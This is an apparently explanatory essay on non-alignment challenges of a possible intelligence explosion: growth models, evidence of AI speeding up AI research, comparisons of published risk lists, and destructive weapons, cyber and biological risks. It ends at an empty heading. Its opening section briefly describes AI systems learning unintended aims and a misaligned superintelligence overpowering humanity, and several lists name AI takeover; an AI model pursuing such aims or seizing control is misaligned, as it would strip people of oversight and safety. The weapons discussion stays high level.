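# Societal Challenges of an Intelligence Explosion Beyond Misalignment

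## What an intelligence explosion is and why it would raise many problems at once

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence. It would begin once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Better systems would find better ways to train their successors, and the number of human specialists would no longer limit the pace of progress. This may never happen. If it did, the effects would spread well beyond AI companies, because systems that can do AI research can probably do much other research too. New weapons, new ways to hold on to power, competition for resources in space, and computer programs that may deserve moral consideration could all arrive within a few years of one another, and each would require decisions that are hard to reverse. Several authors and institutions have tried to list those decisions in advance.

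Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and negotiation. A program that excels only at chess or coding does not qualify. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. It can happen because developers train modern systems on examples and reward behaviour that looks good, rather than specifying the behaviour directly. A system may then learn an aim that fits the examples but goes wrong in other situations. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to overpower humanity, which is why alignment, the effort to prevent misalignment, has received so much attention.

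### From AI research to factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) follow the effects through three stages. Both work at Forethought, which researches how humanity could get through such a period.

An intelligence explosion could happen through software alone. AI systems would improve the algorithms and data used to build AI, the improved systems would do the same job better, and capability would rise without any new chips. But this kind of feedback loop can also die out. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, slightly sped up the work of researchers who went on to design better copiers, but no explosive growth followed. If a first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation achieves only a further 1.5-fold gain, and the gains keep shrinking, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls.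 For growth to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times over. Based on past efficiency gains in software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of that at roughly even.

A technology explosion is a great speed-up of science and engineering in general, driven by AI research labour. It does not strictly need the software loop, so it remains a concern even for readers who expect the loop to stall. In the paper's cautious scenario, there is no loop, and AI just keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful, somewhat more slowly than it does now.

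An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more factories and robots with little human labour. Today, the number of people available to run machines eventually limits industrial growth. Without that limit, industry could put most of its output into expanding itself. In one toy calculation, automated factories take two years to build their own equivalent, and three quarters of them work on building more, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. Growth would be slower at the start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Later, new power stations and chip plants would supply more computing power for AI, which would further speed up AI progress.

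### A century of technology in a decade

The paper's central claim is that a hundred years' worth of technological progress, at the rate of the last century, could happen in ten. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on the number of trained people. AI cognitive labour, meaning all the thinking that running AI systems do, was growing much faster in early 2025. Each year, the hardware available for running models increased about 2.5-fold and models of a given ability became about ten times cheaper to run, so the number of equally capable AI workers could rise about 25-fold a year. That is about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort.

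While AI contributes almost nothing to research, its faster growth barely affects the total. But suppose AI does one unit of research for every hundred that humans do, and that AI's research effort grows 25-fold a year while humans' grows about 4%. After one year, AI does 25 units to humans' 104, and after two years it does 625 to their 108. Total research effort jumps at about the point where the two contributions become comparable.

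More effort does not buy progress in proportion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard formula from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values from economists' work on the years 1930 to 2015, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In the cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. It would therefore grow ten-million-fold over ten years, enough for more than 300 years of progress.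 The decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers, which according to the paper is likely within twenty years and possible much sooner.

The formula's weak point is that it treats research as pure thought, when much research also involves waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, and needs equipment that someone has to pay for and build. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could keep it high even if particle physics did not advance. They add that abundant thinking would make every experiment far better designed. When they give physical inputs a 30% weight in the formula and allow for a further tenfold rise in the effort required, a wide margin still remains.

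But the margin depends heavily on the formula's assumption that enough extra thought can always make up for a fixed stock of laboratories. In a footnote they try a less favorable version, where some experiments have to follow one another and extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, still above the 15% that a tenfold speed-up requires, but they concede that the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. A century of progress in a decade looks fairly likely in fields that rely on computation, but much less certain in medicine.

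AI research faces a version of this problem because new training ideas must be tested on expensive chips. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats cognitive labour and computing power as separate inputs, either of which might run short. Tom Davidson, who takes a software-driven explosion seriously, calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*.

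### How far the acceleration has come

Measurements from late 2026 show AI progress speeding up and AI systems outperforming experts at part of AI research. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's scores on a sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or the expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while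 the same coding agent ran them on a single chip. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this ratio has doubled about every three months for leading models since December 2025. The quality of the final results, leaving computing time aside, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration.

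Neither figure measures the speed of AI progress as a whole. The closest estimate is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models.

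Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so researchers would have to discover methods two to three times as fast. Discovery needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's very uncertain guess is that labour would have to rise about tenfold.

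Other explanations for the speed-up involve little or no help from AI. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break in the trend, so the sudden fall in loss could be two years of ordinary human research producing results at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks progress is accelerating, but also sees little pretraining gain in OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic's speed-up is a delayed version of the gain that OpenAI got in 2024 from training models to reason. On this account, each company sped up once, about twofold, at different times. METR had evidence that AI was responsible, but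 Anthropic redacted most of what the team found informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's reasoning, and the cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself.

AI agents also remain weak at choosing which problems to work on, a skill that TasteVal does not cover. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) compared AI research proposals with what human research communities went on to publish, and found that the agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

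### Why decisions would not speed up with the technology

If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same things would happen on earlier dates. A technology explosion would not work like that, because people would go on reading, arguing and changing their minds at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. At a tenfold pace, an election held every four years would come round after forty years' worth of technological change, and a treaty that took five years to negotiate would answer conditions half a century out of date. (Whether societies would take up new technology that quickly is a separate dispute.)

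They illustrate this by imagining that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived on its actual dates, but that everyone had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the usual time to understand the atomic bomb and the internet.

With less time, leaders might make worse decisions. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been compressed tenfold, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". Institutions also have fixed timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly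 because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI advisers could help officials think faster and better, but someone would still have to read the advice and persuade colleagues to act on it.

### Whether alignment settles everything else

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters in the end. They argue that if alignment fails, humanity will permanently lose control, and agreements about space or the rights of digital beings will make no difference. If it succeeds, humanity will have a helper that can solve the remaining problems far better than anyone can now. This is a serious argument, because plans made with today's limited knowledge may be worth little compared with a superintelligence's advice, and work on them competes with work on alignment.

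MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, which they call "all or nothing". An aligned system does what its developers or users intend, but alignment doesn't determine who those people are or what they want. A perfectly obedient system could help a small group seize a country. Some problems may also become critical before any trustworthy superintelligence exists, because a technology explosion needs only AI that is good enough to do research. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, may be available only before then. They call a development a "grand challenge" if the way it is handled noticeably changes how good a future one can expect. Their list has ten headings, from takeover by misaligned AI to "unknown unknowns", and some are opportunities as much as dangers.

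## Deciding what belongs on the list and gathering candidates

Almost any large change could go on a list of challenges from an intelligence explosion, so anyone compiling one needs a criterion for what to include. That criterion determines much of what the list contains. For example, a list of national security threats will leave out the welfare of computer programs, and a list of harms that AI already causes will not cover who owns other stars.

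### How much has to be at stake

MacAskill and Moorhouse put a number on their test for a grand challenge: decisions about handling the development must change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Expected value is the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability. The percentage is a share of the gap between two extremes: immediate, painless human extinction, and a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motives and works together for the best outcome. Written as a formula, with *V* for the value of the future:

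$$\frac{E[V \mid \text{handled well}] - E[V \mid \text{handled badly}]}{V_{\text{ideal}} - V_{\text{extinction}}} \geq 0.001$$

Suppose extinction scores 0, the ideal civilisation scores 1, and the future's current expected score is 0.5. If humanity survives, the future is worth roughly that much, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points adds 0.001, which just meets the threshold. The paper also gives a milder example, a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. If the regime wasted them completely, the loss would be about 0.005. To reach the threshold, good handling would have to make the seizure 20 percentage points less likely.

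That second case would not count as an existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a threat to destroy humanity's long-term potential, because nearly all of that potential would remain. Ord's definition also depends on what is still possible, whereas the 0.1% test depends on what is likely. If a worldwide dictatorship could in principle fall to a revolution, humanity keeps its potential under Ord's definition, even when the revolution is so improbable that most of the expected value is gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse count that loss. Their test also works for people who do not care about the far future, since someone who values only the next few decades can apply it to those decades.

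Nobody can measure whether a development meets the 0.1% threshold, because the definition relies on the probabilities an idealised observer would assign at the time and on the correct theory of what is valuable (or, if there isn't one, the theory people would prefer after reflection). MacAskill and Moorhouse attach no figure to any of their ten headings. Ethical disagreements can also change what belongs on the list. A reader who is sure that no computer program has experiences will see little at stake in how people treat digital minds, while one who is unsure, and expects there to be trillions of them, may put the subject near the top. How developments are grouped matters too, since several weapons that fall short separately could meet the threshold together. The threshold is best read as showing how large an effect MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, and it is most useful for ruling candidates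 out.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses a looser test in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He looks for ways in which the future could be "durably and dramatically different" depending on how people handle advanced AI. If AI only sped up science, he argues, people would get the same future sooner and would have nothing special to prepare for. A cancer cure that arrives thirty years early would be an enormous benefit, but it fails this test if it was coming anyway. Karnofsky still includes the pace of development as an issue, because society may not be able to adapt to it.

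Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, ask a narrower question in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They ask what problems artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would create for national security. The focus on national security makes their list easy for a defence ministry to use, but it excludes any wrong done only to AI systems, however great.

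### Lists that authors reasoned out for themselves

Karnofsky lists six issues: misaligned AI, imbalances of power, the uses people find for early AI systems, new life forms, policies and norms that might persist through rapid change, and the speed of development. He guesses that he has only scratched the surface. He is confident about the goal in only two areas: it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity, and good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions. On digital minds, for instance, he doubts that anyone can yet say which entities should have rights in terms that will hold up. An issue can easily meet the criteria for the list even if people have no idea what to do about it.

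MacAskill and Moorhouse use a broader set of ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, power-concentrating mechanisms, value lock-in mechanisms, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (changes in how well people reason, alone and together), abundance, and unknown unknowns.

Mitre and Predd's five problems are "wonder weapons" that give a sudden military lead, systemic shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability as countries race towards AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a similar list in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines that a country of geniuses has appeared inside a data centre and asks what should worry a national security adviser. His answers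 are AI systems that pursue their own aims, the use of AI for destruction, the use of AI to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid progress.

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas for making transformative AI go well, other than by working on alignment* (2024) has a more practical purpose, which is to find work that people could start on. That purpose favours problems with an obvious first step. Finnveden's five areas are governance during explosive growth, collective reasoning, the sentience and rights of digital minds, backup plans for misaligned AI, and cooperation between AI systems.

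This kind of reasoning can identify developments that have no precedent, such as a race to settle other star systems, but readers cannot see where someone looked for candidates or what they rejected. Two careful people could start from the same premises and produce different lists, and neither could show that the other had carelessly missed something.

### Lists from the literature and from expert panels

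The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, is much more systematic. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions to put the most promising articles first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find more relevant documents. They read 91 articles in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations between May 2024 and December 2025 led to another 31, for a total of 74 documents containing 1,725 risks.

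To categorize the collected risks, the team started with an existing classification of risks from language models and changed it wherever the risks did not fit. The final version has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. The average document covers eight subdomains, and none covers more than 20, so a compiler who relies on a single framework will probably miss many kinds of risk.

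This method has its own limitations. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the classification they started from influenced how they saw everything they sorted. They left out commentaries, works not in English, and documents about only one kind of risk, so a treatise on space law would not have qualified. They also defined a risk as a possible "unfortunate occurrence", which excludes missed opportunities. Only four of the 74 documents deal specifically with AGI. Given these sources, it is not surprising that no subdomain concerns space. The database also does not record how likely or severe each risk is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, calls it "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", because an auditor cannot learn from it how to measure any particular risk.

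Most of the same team then studied which of the 24 risks matter most, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Assuming governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

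That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because "catastrophic" begins at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The financial threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, which is over $100 trillion, so an event could exceed it and still fall far short of a grand challenge. Because the team supplied the 24 risks, the ratings are also poor evidence of whether any risks are missing.

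The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, had experts propose the items themselves. Its expert group had more than 65 members, according to a summary of the group's June 2024 meeting (OECD, 2024). Through research, discussion and a survey of its members, the group produced 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, then cut each set to ten in its draft report. The ten priority risks in the published version, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), include cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty, as well as failures of alignment and races between developers.

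According to OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), members discussed the survey's early results in September 2023. Open discussion can improve a list, but it gives well-known members more chance to sway the others than an anonymous Delphi round does. By the June meeting, the group disagreed about how much attention AGI deserved. Some members wanted a dedicated stream of work on it, while several thought the field already talked about it too much. One participant suggested prioritizing the risks with the best empirical support. That is a sensible way to compare familiar risks, such as two kinds of fraud, but it would rank anything unprecedented last.

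The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same tendency because it is meant to review published evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. It covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control), and wider effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

### What recurs and what drops out

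In the table, "yes" means that a list gives the item its own heading, or its own subdomain among the 24 in the MIT repository. The table omits Finnveden's areas because they group projects rather than problems, so they do not match the items well enough.

| Item | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Karnofsky | RAND | Amodei | OECD | Slattery and colleagues | Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
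| Misaligned AI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New weapons and cyberattacks | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Concentrated power | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Damaged public reasoning | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Competitive races | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Jobs and inequality | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital minds | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
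| Lasting values and rules | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Space | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Benefits to secure | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Unforeseen effects | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Unreliable or unfair systems | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

Misaligned AI is on every list, and new weapons and concentrated power are each missing from only one. Some of the gaps exist only because a list covers the topic under a different heading. Karnofsky discusses home-made biological weapons under imbalances of power, and manipulative persuasion under early applications. MacAskill and Moorhouse have no heading for jobs, but their section on concentrated power covers the falling share of income that goes to workers, and their section on competitive pressures covers the gradual handover of work and government to AI.

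Space is the clearest example of a topic with its own heading on only one list. Karnofsky mentions settlement beyond Earth, but only as something that digital people would make easier, and does not treat the rules for it as a separate issue. The other lists either focus on the next few years or rely on existing evidence. Both approaches tend to leave out space settlement, so its absence from those lists is only weak evidence that it does not matter.

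Digital minds are better represented in the table than in the literature as a whole. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in only two of their 74 documents but still gave it a subdomain. In the Delphi study, none of the severity scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of its importance, and the chart comparing severity omits AI welfare. The scale also left out harm to animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse name factory farming among the great problems that earlier technology created, but no list in the table gives animals a heading.

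Lists also often omit problems that arise when many AI systems interact, which appear in only 7% of the repository's documents. Lists based on literature and panels are strong on harms that have already begun, while lists based on reasoning from an intelligence explosion are strong on things that have never happened. Anyone compiling a new list would benefit from starting with one of each.

### When agreement is not independent

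Six lists have a heading for concentrated power, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of their authors have worked together or read the same few papers. Finnveden used to work at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. The blog post *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane* mentions that Tom Davidson, now MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, used to work at Open Philanthropy too. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer readers to a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on seizures of power, and to one by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on lock-in. Karnofsky refers his readers to Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for more on the rights of digital minds.

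Funding also links these sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the MIT repository, though Slattery and colleagues state that it had no role in the design or analysis. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but all five members of the core research team had also worked on the repository, and they used its list of risks. The study therefore measures how experts rate those categories and is not an independent discovery of them.

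Because of these connections, Karnofsky's agreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse should add only a little confidence in an entry. The connections don't make any entry wrong, and people may think alike because the argument is good. Agreement between RAND and the OECD on concentrated power should add more confidence, because they serve different readers and used different methods. The OECD group still has a link to work on misalignment through Stuart Russell, one of its three co-chairs, who directs a research centre on keeping AI compatible with human interests.

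### Overlapping, vivid and missing items

Overlapping categories can distort a ranking as well as a count. In the Delphi study, "dangerous capabilities" includes an AI system's ability to help develop weapons, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI for that purpose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Both categories are in the top five, so the ranking may include part of the same worry twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise put loyal automated armies under both concentrated power and value lock-in, and engineered pathogens under both weapons and blackmail. Overlap does little harm in an essay, where it shows how problems connect, but it matters more when somebody has to divide money or staff between categories. One remedy is to write down the decision each category requires and merge categories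 that require the same one.

Vivid dangers may also get more attention than dull ones. Readers will remember a hangar full of insect-sized killer drones more easily than the question of who pays when an AI agent causes damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise that question along with several others about identifying agents and their users, and say that people have given such matters very little thought. Yet they put these questions under the same heading as the moral status of digital minds, which gets most of the space. Nobody has tested how far vividness shapes these lists. The Delphi results are somewhat reassuring, because competitive dynamics, an abstract item with no memorable image attached, tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. Experts who must rate every item on a fixed list can't forget the dull ones, as they might if asked what worries them.

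Challenges that people forget to list are a smaller problem than those nobody has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse include "unknown unknowns" because their list leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, which they think might be most of them. New concepts are even harder to predict, and could change how people see the other nine headings. They point out that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the following century would have missed many of its main challenges. Nobody can assign "unknown unknowns" to a ministry or say when they have been dealt with, but including them supports keeping some people and money uncommitted and revising the list often.

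The MIT team does revise its list. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records growth from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. New frameworks that qualify may be getting harder to find. Slattery and colleagues accepted 22 of the 44 documents that people recommended up to March 2025, but only nine of the next 78. This may mean the search is nearly complete, but only for what people have already written down.

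## Destructive technologies and the risk of war

Nearly every list of these challenges includes new weapons, usually as one item, but new technologies can create two separate problems. They can do more damage than older ones, or let more people do the same damage. They can also give governments a stronger reason to use weapons they already have. Laboratories, software companies and suppliers of genetic material can limit access to dangerous tools, while the incentives for war are mostly a matter for governments and their armed forces.

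### More destruction, in more hands

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four kinds of weapon. Of these, disease has the clearest precedent, since the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. They think an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. Without large defensive preparations, a single release could kill most people on Earth, and cheaper biological tools would let more people attempt such a release.

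Their second example is the drone swarm. Engineers have already built winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and building a swarm now costs much less than protecting against one. The third is a far larger nuclear arsenal. The power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and a much larger industrial base could increase it greatly. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter (severe cooling from the smoke of burning cities), citing a single analysis by the research group Rethink Priorities. Arsenals many times larger would make such a winter much more likely.

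The fourth technology, atomically precise manufacturing, would build objects molecule by molecule, somewhat like a 3D printer. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also the other weapons on the list, or "mirror" bacteria that human immune systems could hardly fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already assemble proteins this way. That proves molecular machines are possible, but a machine that can build almost anything is a much bigger step, so this technology is the most speculative of the four.

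Peaceful industry could also do great damage. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, roughly 5,000 times what humanity produces now, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C.

Cyber weapons are prominent in RAND's work, though they are not among the four. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony based on the RAND paper of the same name, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He also warned that AI could act as a "malicious mentor", guiding people without expertise through making malicious software or other dangerous weapons.

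### A drone for every person

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, one big hangar could hold enough tiny killer drones to assign one to every living person. A footnote gives the calculation. It allows each drone a box measuring 4 × 4 × 2 cm, assumes ten billion drones, and compares the total with a real hangar. But it gives the volume of the box as 16 cubic centimetres, when the correct figure is 32. The corrected sum is:

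$$10^{10} \times 32\ \text{cm}^3 = 320{,}000\ \text{m}^3 \;>\; 76 \times 180 \times 19\ \text{m}^3 \approx 260{,}000\ \text{m}^3$$

The hangar would therefore hold about 8.1 billion drones packed without gaps, rather than ten billion. The lower figure is close to the number of people alive. Two such hangars would hold all ten billion, so the error hardly affects the main point that storage would not be much of an obstacle.

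The paper also infers that such a force could be built quickly and in secret, but the calculation supports this much less. Hiding finished drones is easier than hiding the factories that make them. To make ten billion in a year, those factories would have to finish about 317 every second. Someone would then have to move the drones within range of people all over the world. An industrial explosion might provide the factories, but someone would probably notice them.

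### Reasons to strike first

Nuclear-armed states deter one another because each expects the other to retaliate. If one state built a truly effective missile defence, it could attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the defence was ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a security dilemma, and it means a purely defensive technology could help start a war.

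They also discuss Thucydides' Trap, the idea that a leading power may go to war with a rival that is about to overtake it. A power that is falling behind can also have a reason to attack. If the United States were pulling away from China, China might use force to stop it while China still could. A technology explosion could produce either situation by upsetting the balance of power.

The "wonder weapons" that RAND describes would create a similar temptation. Mitre gives the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot launch one in return. He discusses the race to build advanced AI separately, under "instability". In that race, governments' beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as the actual progress, and a mistaken belief could lead to a pre-emptive attack.

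The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that an attacker would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can fully rehearse. A near-perfect defence would be even harder, because the other side could add decoys or stop relying on missiles. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, which Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence, shows how a state might respond.

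North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear damage, so how much it cares about the outcome can matter as much as its strength. Even an enormous economic lead from AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another.

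This is a persuasive reason not to expect the first country with advanced AI to dominate the others. It applies less to the many countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that early users of AI might seize territory from them. Panic also remains a risk. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike would have failed. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but thinks mutual fear during a crisis could be more dangerous. He also expects states to respond to any weakening of deterrence with new weapons, which would bring their own risks.

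The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. They could both be right about the risks, since a race can be both fast and secret. Making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, as Fearon recommends, would help in either case.

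### The cyber record

The CVE catalogue lists publicly known software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tally had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing their backlogs and open-source projects getting proper scrutiny for the first time.

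Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% for 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, also found 1.4% for the first half of the year. This figure is the number of flaws newly found to be under attack divided by the number newly published, so it can fall just because researchers publish more. Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help. Attackers therefore seem no more likely to use these flaws than others, although he warns that evidence of attacks often appears months or years later.

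Because the total number of flaws is growing, a steady share still means that more are attacked. VulnCheck recorded 495 attacked flaws in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen gives 1,363 for the year up to mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers, whose count is much smaller, found 141 exploited flaws between January and August, up from 127 in all of 2025. Garrity's evidence on whether attacks are coming sooner is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, but the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year.

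None of these counts measures damage. In the first half of 2026, a third of the flaws newly under attack were in software for managing websites, and attacks on such software are far less serious than disabling a country's armed forces. The counts are also poor evidence about Mitre's wonder weapon, because a government that found the necessary flaws would keep them secret.

### Evidence on biological weapons

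With biological weapons, Fearon worries less about states than about individuals and small groups. States have reasons for restraint, since an enemy might retaliate in kind and a disease might spread to their own people. But he argues that if AI let anyone make and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

Whether AI will do that is much less certain. Mitre notes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, though he adds that advances in related fields are making the practical work easier. Fearon sees large-scale production and delivery as a major obstacle for small groups, but says a contagious disease might avoid it. He also cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, who found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

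AI companies' safety reports and independent uplift studies can both help settle this, but they measure different things. A company may test whether its model can answer expert questions or find mistakes in a laboratory plan. Good results show that the model has relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner could do the physical work with its help. If the company then adds safeguards, it may be doing so only because it could not rule out a danger.

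Uplift studies test more directly how much practical help an AI model gives. Researchers give some beginners a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same harmless tasks, and compare the results. The difference measures how much that model helped with those tasks. Researchers can't learn from it how many people would attempt an attack, and a small difference gives little reassurance about later, more capable models. Neither Fearon nor MacAskill and Moorhouse base their arguments on such results. Their arguments justify taking the danger seriously, but don't establish how large it is.

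### Whether defence keeps up

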